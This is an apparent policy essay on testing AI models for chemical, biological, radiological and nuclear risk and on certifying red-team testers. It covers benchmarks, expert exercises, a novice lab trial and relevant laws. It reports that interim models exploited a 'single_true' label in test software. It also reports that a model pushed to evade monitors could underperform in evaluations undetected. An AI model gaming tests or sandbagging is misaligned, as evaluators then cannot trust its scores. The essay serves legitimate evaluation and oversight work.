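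| Benchmark | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

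Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and rarely write down. OpenAI suspects that learning it is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so the questions focus on experiments that have gone wrong. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and as a precaution the company decided to treat it as High.

Adjusting for refusals changed one of the results. Without the adjustment, Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test, well short of the experts. The model declined to answer 16 of the 60 questions fully, and OpenAI counted these as correct to get an upper bound of 90%. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%, which is also above the threshold.

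Running a benchmark takes software skill and experience in getting a model's best performance. It also takes biologists to write the questions and notice when a score is misleading. OpenAI found one such case in a protein test that it has now retired. Each problem offered five candidates, exactly one of which was right, but the models weren't supposed to know how many were. Some interim versions of the model worked it out from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". The finished model scored zero on the test. Picking one candidate at random for each problem would be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero may reflect how the model handled the format as much as its knowledge of biology.

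Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish the stronger ones. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. A newer concern is that a model might do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. Astra was following OpenAI's instructions, and the result is not evidence that it hid any biological knowledge, but it makes low scores harder to trust.

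For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished. The tests cover how changes to a protein or virus affect its behaviour, in systems chosen as stand-ins for more dangerous work. Astra scored below the threshold on every test. It came closest on one involving a virus used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as the previous model's 0.529. The finding "None above Critical" is much less certain than the decimals suggest, because OpenAI based the thresholds for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary.

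### Experts working with the model

A benchmark can test only questions that someone thought of beforehand. Experts who work with a model for hours can follow up a promising answer, combine several answers and judge whether the result would work. Expert testing costs far more and requires people who know the field well enough to tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why that skill matters. One of its tests concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to OpenAI, Astra's answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, which left its practical value uncertain. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar result from an earlier model, whose approach got past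 certain screening systems but would have been inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out. The automated score alone would have made both models look more dangerous than the experts judged them to be.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Teams had 16 hours to produce a scientific report with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses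 but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

On these figures, the model did in two working days what would otherwise have taken fifteen, but its output was mostly unworkable. That clearly falls short of a threshold about replacing rare experts. The result would have been harder to judge under the older wording, which was about significantly helping threat actors.

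The estimated time savings are also less reliable than they look, because they come from graders' estimates and participants' opinions, and people often misjudge how long they would have taken with other tools. Comparing the results with a second group doing the same task without the model would have made the estimate more reliable. The exercise could also have understated the model's abilities, because teams reported significant operational problems, sometimes caused by the software around the model.

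Tests like these are hard to repeat for every release. In its independent assessment of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's finding on CB-2 depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated test for that threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks and expert exercises don't show whether a beginner with a model can do the work at a laboratory bench. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised controlled trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers chose at random who got the model, so any large difference between the groups should be due to the model and not to the people.

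The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them internet access with all AI tools blocked, and the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI models, but no laboratory instruction, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

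The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The middle three represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI access cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

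There were some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

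The trial can't support the claim that AI gives novices no dangerous help, though people have cited it as evidence for that. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people in either group did so that the trial lost most of its power to detect a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

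Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone. Doubling the odds of success would raise that to about 12%, and a trial of this size would miss the change nearly two times in three. Tripling them would raise it to about 17%, and the trial would still miss the change more than a quarter of the time. By a standard approximation, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would need more than 400 people in each group, several times as many as took part.

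The study rules out the most alarming possibility for the models of that summer, that any beginner with a chatbot could do this work, because more than nine in ten participants failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that text can only describe. AI users also struggled to notice when a model recommended the wrong materials or produced an incorrect DNA sequence.

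That evidence is now old. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 partway through. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and ordinary people have had another year of practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, so it can't show how often a novice would complete a whole project.

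A trial like this requires a working laboratory, ethics approval, statisticians and staff who can supervise beginners safely. It also takes much longer than a typical pre-release test. SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, while the trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks and its results took another six months. A law that required a trial before every release would either delay every model by months or produce rushed trials too small to detect an effect. It would be more realistic to run trials regularly and use benchmarks in between to check how much more capable a new model is than the last one tested.

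### Who tested the newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 series has the clearest record of outside biological testing. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, as it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and would later test GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, two versions with safeguards, and the release candidate. According to OpenAI, Astra scored just under 58% on each of two virology tests, the highest scores SecureBio had seen, but did slightly worse than its predecessor on two other knowledge tests. Working alone from published papers, the helpful-only version rebuilt AI tools for biology to 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra's capability was High, not Critical.

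The record for Anthropic's models is thinner. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. But METR tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR (2026) says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model cites outside testing to support the company's finding on AI research. For chemical and biological weapons, the summary relies on Anthropic's own evaluations, which put the model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

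METR's testing does not cover weapons risk, though a reader who saw "tested before release by external evaluators" might well assume that it did. Any rule that requires outside testing should therefore specify which risks the testing must cover.

Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The same model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biological safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the experts in the 16-hour exercise may have come from outside the company, but Anthropic drew the conclusion. An outside participant in a developer's test has no say in how the developer interprets the results.

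Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts the method behind it. He says that with each model the scores rise a little and the company decides they haven't risen enough, without making clear what score would be enough. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have made these models fail, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

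The evidence partly supports his doubt. Anthropic based its case for Opus 5.5 partly on the grounds that the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable for one release, but it depends on the weaknesses fading gradually enough for testers to notice. A model's poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing might improve abruptly, through a new training method or because someone combines the model with a second system that checks its ideas. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem when it describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or different software could bring out abilities that no tester saw.

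A developer could reduce the problem by publishing in advance which test result would exceed its risk threshold. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that covers both how developers run the tests and how the results inform decisions. A published threshold would not predict a jump, but it would stop a company from deciding afterward that the threshold had been too low.

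### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risk

Nearly all the evidence above concerns biology. OpenAI has a joint category for biological and chemical risk, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both because it believes a biological attack could do more harm. This is a sensible way to divide limited effort, but it doesn't establish whether a model that is good at virology is equally good at the chemistry an attacker would need. That uncertainty matters little at the High level, where OpenAI's models already have safeguards for both. At the Critical level, however, a model could make a major advance in chemistry that protein and virus tests would not detect.

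Radiological and nuclear risks get even less public attention. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but none for radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a separate heading for radiological and nuclear risks, but the company's summary for Opus 5.5 gives a finding only for chemical and biological risks.

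Some of this difference is justified. Nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to make and that governments guard closely, so a lack of knowledge is less likely to be what stops a small group. Radioactive sources are more common, but getting one is probably harder than understanding what it does. Much of the nuclear knowledge is also classified, so a private tester can't write realistic questions without a government's help, or publish the results afterwards. It is also hard to imagine a nuclear equivalent of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners practised on a harmless stand-in.

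A report headed "CBRN evaluation" may contain a detailed study of biological risk, an inference about chemical risk, and very little on radiological or nuclear risk. An auditor should give a separate finding for each of the four, including "not tested" where no tests were done.

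## How a certification scheme for red-team experts could work

An auditor needs people who know each of the four weapon types to give a separate finding on each. It also needs people who can get the best performance out of a model and people who can design a sound test. Developers and regulators have little besides CVs and reputations to judge such people by. No certificate for testing AI models for CBRN risk appears to exist, so a law that required certified testers would also have to create the certificate.

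ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people in any trade, provides much of the procedure. It covers how a certification body should decide what certified people need to know, examine candidates fairly and withdraw certificates. It doesn't list what a red-teamer should know. ISO/IEC published the third edition in March 2026, but the rules discussed below follow the full draft of February 2025, whose clause headings are almost the same.

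The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It treats education, training and work experience separately, as qualifications. A doctorate in virology is therefore a qualification, but it does not show whether its holder can tell if a model's advice would work.

### The job and the skills it needs

Under the standard, a certification body starts with a job analysis that identifies the tasks, the competence each one requires, and how to examine that competence. Specialists in the field must take part, and no single interest may dominate.

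A CBRN red-teamer would first turn a worry about misuse into a question that a test can answer. The tester would then get the model to perform as well as it could for a capable misuser, look for ways past the safeguards, and judge whether the model's answers would work in practice. Finally, the tester would report the findings only to people entitled to see them.

| Competence | What the person must be able to do | What can happen without it |
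|---|---|---|
| Weapons-domain knowledge | Tell a workable answer from one that only sounds plausible | The team overrates a polished answer or misses a dangerous one |
| Elicitation (drawing out what a model can do) | Get the model's best performance and look for gaps in its safeguards | A low score reflects the tester's limits, not the model's |
| Test design and statistics | Choose the comparison and sample size, and state how certain the result is | The team reads "no difference found" as "no difference" |
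| Safe handling of findings | Decide who may see what, and store it securely | The report itself helps an attacker |

Red-team experts and auditors should have separate certificates, because an existing syllabus for AI auditors would not cover red-teaming. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes research with the Alan Turing Institute that found auditors of a company's governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deeper technical knowledge. Someone who can judge whether a company follows its own safety policy may not be able to attack its model effectively, and vice versa.

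### Certifying people, teams or firms

ISO/IEC 17024 covers individuals. A personal certificate follows the tester from one employer to the next, so a tester who behaves badly can't escape a withdrawal by changing firms. But few people have all four competences, so a scheme that required all four from every tester would certify almost nobody.

The scheme should also accredit firms, because certifying individual experts does not check how well a firm secures its computers, keeps records and manages conflicts of interest.

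The quality of a red-team exercise depends mostly on what the testers can do together. Suppose three testers each find half of the flaws in a model's safeguards. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the team finds 87.5% of the flaws. If they all trained in the same place and miss the same flaws, the team finds only 50%. Three mediocre testers with different backgrounds can therefore outperform one very good tester, but a certification scheme that examines testers only individually would not measure how much they find as a team.

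A team certificate with named roles would work better. Each team would have a lead tester, an elicitation specialist, a statistician, someone responsible for security, and a specialist in the weapon domain, such as a virologist. One person could fill two roles, but not all five. Each member would hold a personal certificate for their role, which ISO/IEC 17024 allows because a certificate can cover a single role or function. The team would then take a practical exam together. If the virologist left, the team's certificate would lapse until another certified virologist took over.

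The standard has no procedure for certifying a group, so a regulator would have to add the team exam, perhaps as a condition of accrediting the firm. Teams also change from job to job. A strict rule on membership changes could leave a regulator suspending certificates every month, but a loose one would let a firm pass the exam with its best people and then send others to do the work. A reasonable compromise would be to let certified people replace each other within a role and require a new team exam once half the members had changed.

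### Why one certificate can't cover all four weapon domains

An expert in toxic chemicals has no special ability to judge an answer about growing a virus. A nuclear engineer may know a lot about reactors but very little about the commercial radioactive sources that matter for a radiological weapon. The exam for a single "CBRN" certificate would have to either cover every field in depth, so that hardly anyone would pass, or cover each one lightly, so that passing would be weak evidence of expertise in any of them.

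The domains also differ in how an examiner could test candidates. Biologists can set practical tasks with harmless organisms, but secrecy would stop a private body from setting or marking a realistic nuclear exam. ISO/IEC accepts in the standard's introduction that jobs involving government operations may need alternatives to certification. For testing AI models for nuclear risk, the alternative would probably be to use government specialists whose own laboratories have already assessed and cleared them.

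Elicitation, statistics and the handling of findings are much the same in every domain, so the scheme could have a common core and four domain certificates. Certified people would have to agree to claim competence only within the scope of their certificate, as the standard requires. A virologist could then sign the biological part of a report but not the chemical part, and a developer could not use that one signature to present a biology test as a CBRN test.

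Four certificates is a practical number to start with, provided that each one lists any specialisms the person has shown. Biology could be split further, since an expert on viruses may not be an expert on bacteria or toxins. But every extra certificate needs its own exam and examiners, and some would have only a handful of candidates.

### Entry conditions and vetting

The standard allows a scheme to set entry conditions, but they must match the competences in the job analysis. Requiring a doctorate would need evidence that people without one can't do the job. For the domain role, a few years of supervised laboratory work is easier to defend, because it teaches the unwritten knowledge that the specialist has to recognise in a model's answers. The elicitation role may need no formal entry condition. A certification body also must not restrict access through undue cost or by requiring membership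 of an association.

A certification body could earn income from training, but ISO/IEC treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality. The body may not suggest that its own course makes the exam easier, or require that course where an equivalent exists. The people who decide whether to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined that candidate.

ISO/IEC 17024 covers competence in much more detail than whether a competent person is safe to trust. That hardly matters in most trades, but a certified red-team tester may work with a model that has its refusals turned off, read its most dangerous answers, and learn where a product's safeguards are weak. The scheme therefore needs to check each candidate's identity, employment history, conflicts of interest, and links to violent groups or hostile governments. These checks should come before the exam, because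 an attacker who took it would learn something about how safeguards fail.

Vetting could exclude people a red team needs. Security clearances often depend on citizenship, which would rule out many qualified scientists, and a conviction for hacking in someone's youth might rule out a skilled tester. The depth of the check could depend on the role, since someone who attacks filters using harmless questions needs a lighter check than someone who reads unfiltered answers about pathogens. Candidates who fail should be able to appeal and should learn the reason, unless disclosing it would expose an intelligence source.

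### An exam with 20 planted flaws

A written exam can test statistics and security rules, but the elicitation role and the team need a practical exam. Examiners could take a model with a full set of safeguards and plant 20 flaws in them, using a harmless subject such as watch repair as the forbidden one. Some flaws would let help with watch repair through the filters, some would keep the account monitoring from flagging a suspicious customer, and a few would affect the developer's own test results, such as a scoring rule that counts an empty answer as a refusal. To pass, candidates would have to find at least 14 flaws in two days.

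To see how well this separates good testers from weak ones, suppose a tester has the same chance, p, of finding each flaw, and that finding one makes no difference to the chance of finding another. The number found then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly 14, 15 and so on up to 20:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

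C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of 20. For a tester who finds 80% of flaws, the chance of finding one particular set of 14 and missing the other six is 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2⁶, or about 0.0000028. There are C(20, 14) = 38,760 such sets, so the chance of finding exactly 14 flaws is about 10.9%. The table gives the other probabilities.

| Flaws found | Tester who finds 80% | Tester who finds 50% |
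|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 13.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 19 | 5.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Chance of passing | 91.3% | 5.8% |

The better tester passes about 91% of the time and the weaker one about 6%. The same format could test domain specialists, who would get 20 answers from a model on a harmless laboratory method and judge which ones would work. Someone who guessed at random would get half of these yes-or-no judgments right on average, and would also pass about 6% of the time.

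Twenty flaws are too few to separate testers near the pass mark. A tester who finds 60% of flaws passes 25% of the time, and one who finds 70% passes 61% of the time. Doubling the exam to 40 flaws with a pass mark of 28 would raise the chance of passing to about 96% for a tester who finds 80% of flaws and cut it to less than 1% for one who finds 50%. It would also double the number of flaws that someone has to invent and keep secret.

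A 6% pass rate for weak testers can still matter if most candidates are weak. Suppose 20 strong candidates, who find 80% of flaws, and 80 weak ones, who find half, sit the exam. About 18 of the strong candidates and five of the weak ones would pass, so roughly one in five certificates would go to a weak candidate. Retakes make this worse, because a weak candidate has a 16% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if every attempt uses new flaws.

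The scoring must also penalise false alarms. Otherwise a candidate could report 200 suspected flaws and collect 14 real ones by luck. Examiners should count a flaw only if the candidate can reproduce it, and should deduct marks for incorrect reports. Including one safeguard without flaws would help, since testers in real work don't know in advance how many flaws there are, if any.

### What would break the exam

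A few leaked flaws can make the exam much easier to pass. If five of the 20 leak, the tester who normally finds half needs only nine of the other 15, and the chance of passing rises from 6% to 30%. If eight leak, it rises to 61%. ISO/IEC requires certification bodies to address the threats from reusing exam material, have candidates sign confidentiality agreements, verify each candidate's identity, supervise the exam and check the results for signs of cheating. A sudden jump in how many people find one particular flaw would be such a sign. The best protection is a large stock of flaws that examiners retire after a few uses, but they then have to show that each new set is as hard as the last.

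The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 flaws come from four mistakes, with five flaws each, and a candidate who spots a mistake finds all five. The candidate then has to spot three of the four mistakes to reach 14 flaws. The strong tester now passes 82% of the time and the weak one 31%, because the exam effectively has only four questions. If 14 of the flaws are easy, a candidate can also pass without finding any hard ones, so the scheme should set a separate minimum for the hard flaws.

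A deeper problem is that examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of, while the most dangerous flaws in a real model may be ones nobody has foreseen. In the standard's terms, this is a question of validity, meaning evidence that an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. Examiners could make the exam more realistic by using flaws that developers had found and fixed in old models, if the developers agreed to share them. The scheme should also track how many real flaws candidates go on to find. If people who scored 18 find no more than people who scored 12, the exam is not measuring the skill it is meant to certify.

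Developers release new models every few months, so an exam that takes a year to write would be out of date by the time it was first used. Examiners could keep the same structure and pass mark, and plant new flaws in a current model for each sitting.

Candidates will also want to use AI to find the flaws. Banning it would make the exam unrealistic, because testers already use AI in their work. But if an AI agent can find 14 of the flaws on its own, a certificate shows only that the holder had access to the agent. Before each sitting, the examiners should give the exam to the best available agent working alone. If it passes, they need to use flaws that are harder to find.

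### Expiry, complaints and withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17024 lets a certification scheme choose how long its certificates last, but the scheme must justify the interval by considering factors such as how fast the technology changes, how mature the field is, and how much harm an incompetent person could do. All three favor a short interval for red-team experts. Elicitation skills go out of date fastest, so a certificate in them might last a year. Laboratory knowledge changes more slowly, so recertifying domain specialists every three years would probably be enough.

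A yearly exam with 20 new flaws would be a burden for everyone, and a shorter one would not work well. With five flaws and a pass mark of four, more than a quarter of testers who find 80% of flaws would fail, and almost a fifth of those who find 50% would pass. It would be better to review each tester's recent work and have an examiner mark a sample of their test records without knowing whose they are. A signed statement that the tester has kept up to date is not enough, because under the standard, a self-declaration alone doesn't count as an impartial assessment.

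Anyone affected by a tester's work should be able to complain to the certification body. The body must investigate, and the complaint should be settled by people who were not involved in the matter. Leaking findings, inventing results and hiding a conflict of interest are clear grounds for withdrawing certification. Missing a flaw is not, because even a tester who finds 80% of flaws misses four out of 20 on average, but a pattern of misses across several models could be.

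A developer whose launch is delayed by a red team's report has a motive to complain about the team. The scheme should therefore reject complaints that merely dispute a finding, and should let testers keep working while it investigates other complaints. The exception is a suspected security breach, such as a leak, where it makes sense to suspend the tester before investigating. If the scheme withdraws a tester's certificate, someone should recheck the reports that the tester has already signed.

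Customers and regulators need to know whether a certificate is still valid. Under the standard, the certification body must confirm this on request, but it doesn't have to publish a list of names. Not publishing one is safer, because a list of people who know how to get weapons advice out of AI models would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services.

### Who would set the exam and who certifies the certifiers

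The people best able to write the exam mostly work for AI developers, model-testing firms or governments. Developers know the safeguards but want lenient testers. Testing firms could write an exam that suits their own staff and keeps out competitors. Government scientists know the most about weapons, but a government that regulates, buys and promotes AI has its own interests.

ISO/IEC separates the owner of a scheme from the body that runs it, and the owner can be a public authority. A government could own the CBRN scheme and appoint a committee drawn from all these groups to write the job analysis and approve the flaws. An independent certification body would run the exam and decide who passes. The exam would still draw on developers' knowledge, but developers could not veto who tests their models.

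The committee will have to choose the first examiners before anyone is certified. Because the field is small, these examiners will also know many of the candidates, and the standard lists familiarity as a threat to impartiality. The committee could start with a small group of testers whose past findings developers have confirmed, have them sit an exam written by colleagues abroad, and bar them from deciding on anyone they have recently worked with. Automatically certifying everyone already in the field would be quicker, but it would exempt the most influential testers from the only check on their competence.

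An accreditation body checks the certification body. ISO notes that its standard can be used for accreditation, peer assessment or designation by a government. Accreditation bodies belong to international arrangements under which they recognise each other's work, such as the multilateral agreement mentioned in European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*.

These accreditors are good at checking procedures, such as whether a body supervised its exam, kept its records and handled its appeals properly. They are unlikely to know whether the 20 flaws resemble those in a real model, or whether the marking scheme accepts a biological answer that would fail in the laboratory. The accreditor would have to bring in outside specialists to judge those questions, and the scheme's owner should require it to do so.

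The system also changes slowly. The accreditation body IAS (2026) describes a 36-month transition to the new edition of the standard. One of the main changes is a set of rules for certification bodies that use AI, for example to mark exams. They must keep a human in charge, have specialists check the results, and tell candidates when they are dealing with an AI. A red-team exam that produces thousands of pages of transcripts will almost certainly need AI marking, so a new scheme should adopt these rules from the start.

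### What Illinois and California ask of an auditor's skills

None of the new American laws contains a scheme like this. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version before final passage, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, "including experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. A firm that has hired such experts before could meet this test without putting one of them on the audit. Levi and colleagues summarise the signed Act as requiring technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which sounds stricter. Neither wording mentions biology, chemistry or nuclear physics.

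The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer may redact parts of the published copy, but the state's Attorney General would still have some way to ask who did the work. Opponents of the bill objected that no nationally recognised standards for auditing AI existed. *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies* reports that lawmakers responded with amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications, among other changes, but a clause about qualifications doesn't supply the missing standard.

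California's SB 813 goes further, because a state agency will decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation. In GovBuddy's copy of the law, applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether they employ or engage "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". Its procedures for suspending or ending a designation must consider lapses in cybersecurity, misleading applications and conduct that casts doubt on competence. The agency would therefore assess the competence of organisations rather than certify individual experts, and the meaning of "sufficient" will be unclear until the agency defines it.

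The standard operating procedure is the part of registration under AB 1405 that comes closest to testing competence, because the auditor must explain in it the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The law also requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary skills, including specialised expertise, which fits the idea of a team certificate well. But according to CalMatters' copy of the law, the exemption for licensed accountants also covers this rule, as long as they follow their own profession's standards.

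AB 1405 may not apply to red-teamers. A "covered AI audit" is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California doesn't require anyone to red-team a model for CBRN risk before release, so a biosecurity group could probably do this work without registering.

AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt further professional standards on competence, and SB 813 directs it to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria. If a sound CBRN certificate existed by the end of 2027, California could recognise it without passing another law. Illinois could accept the same certificate as evidence of "demonstrated competence", at least for the parts of an audit that deal with weapons testing.

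### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

Britain is furthest along in planning to certify people. The UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, its term for checking that AI systems are trustworthy: certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with people. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and it may suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. There were also too few standards to accredit firms against. The government also found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

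The government's first step was to set up a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's tasks for its first year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and an account of what information assurers need from their clients. Auditing will probably be the first specialism to have a certificate. In June 2026, when the consortium started, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported that the field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* reported that work on the framework and the code was under way.

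The consortium has not decided whether to certify people or register them. The two options differ less in Britain than they would in California, because professional registration in Britain normally means that an authority has assessed someone's skills against a standard, as with dentists.

The British plan covers all kinds of AI assurance, from recruitment software to hospital systems. Its founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, but none specialises in weapons or biosecurity, and none of the five workstreams covers CBRN. A general certificate could cover the shared material on ethics, evidence and independence, but another body would have to build the weapons modules. The obvious candidate is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for security risks.

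### Certificates already on sale

Several companies now sell certificates in AI red teaming. OffSec, a security training company, awards its OSAI+ certificate to candidates who pass a 24-hour practical exam in attacking AI-enabled systems. The course has 50 to 100 hours of material, costs at least $1,749, and covers attacks on language models, on groups of AI agents working together, and on the databases and infrastructure around them. OffSec expects learners to have solid cybersecurity fundamentals and a basic familiarity with AI. EC-Council launched a rival certificate in February 2026 that covers both attacking AI systems and engineering their defences, according to Securium Academy's *OffSec OSAI+ vs EC-Council COASP*, a comparison by a training vendor.

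CREST, a non-profit cybersecurity body, accredits firms. Its August 2026 standard sets requirements for companies that test products built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says the standard was needed because buyers had no independent way to check whether a testing company understood the technology, and conventional security testers may never have seen some of the new kinds of attack. A separate accreditation that CREST (2026) introduced a month earlier covers how security firms use AI in their own services, so a company could hold it without ever having tested an AI model.

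These schemes are useful models for the exam, since a 24-hour practical test is much better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice paper. But success in cybersecurity is usually easy to recognise, because the tester either gets into the system or doesn't. A CBRN tester who gets past a filter must still judge whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon. The published outlines of these certificates include no preparation for making that judgement, or for storing an answer too dangerous to put in an ordinary report.

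A CBRN scheme could still count OSAI+ or a similar credential towards certification for the elicitation role. ISO/IEC 17024 lets a certification body take another body's work into account if it has records showing that the results are equivalent to its own requirements.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | How it checks competence | CBRN knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Third-party auditors | Requires "demonstrated competence"; no body confirms it | Not required |
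| California SB 813 | Organisations seeking IVO status | State agency assesses applications; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Not named |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling covered AI audits | No exam; auditor judges its own staff | Not named |
| UK consortium | AI assurance professionals | Not settled; skills framework in preparation | Not in the workstreams |
| OffSec OSAI+ | Individuals | 24-hour practical exam | Not in the listed topics |
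| CREST, August 2026 | Cybersecurity firms | Assessment against a standard | Standard concerns cybersecurity |

### Keeping a route open for unconventional testers

Certification could shut out people who are good at breaking safeguards but have no degree, no employer and no wish to sit an exam. This would be a serious loss, because they may try attacks that the examiners never thought of, and an exam with planted flaws is worst at testing for those. Fees, vetting and the time it takes to apply also make it harder for them to get certified. Certification could also make red teams more alike. People who have prepared for the same exam are more likely to miss the same flaws, so a team of three may find little more than one person would.

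The scheme could reduce the loss by letting anyone who passes the vetting sit the elicitation exam, whatever their background. It could also let members of the public without certificates attack a model's safeguards using harmless stand-in questions. The developer would pay for flaws that it could reproduce, and a certified team would then check whether the same flaws let through anything dangerous. The law would require only the people who sign the findings to be certified, and a developer would have to respond to any reproducible flaw, no matter who found it.

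This route would not let uncertified testers use a model with its refusals off or read its answers about real pathogens, so they could help test safeguards but not measure what the model can do. Some flaws may also appear only when the subject is a real weapon, so harmless questions would miss them. Developers would have to pay promptly and fairly, or people with something valuable to report might sell it elsewhere.

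The regulator could compare the two routes by running both on the same models. If certified teams consistently found serious flaws that the open testers had missed, that would justify the cost of the scheme. If the open testers found just as many serious flaws as the certified teams, the regulator should make the exam harder or stop requiring the certificate for that part of the work.

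## What certifying testers has achieved in other fields

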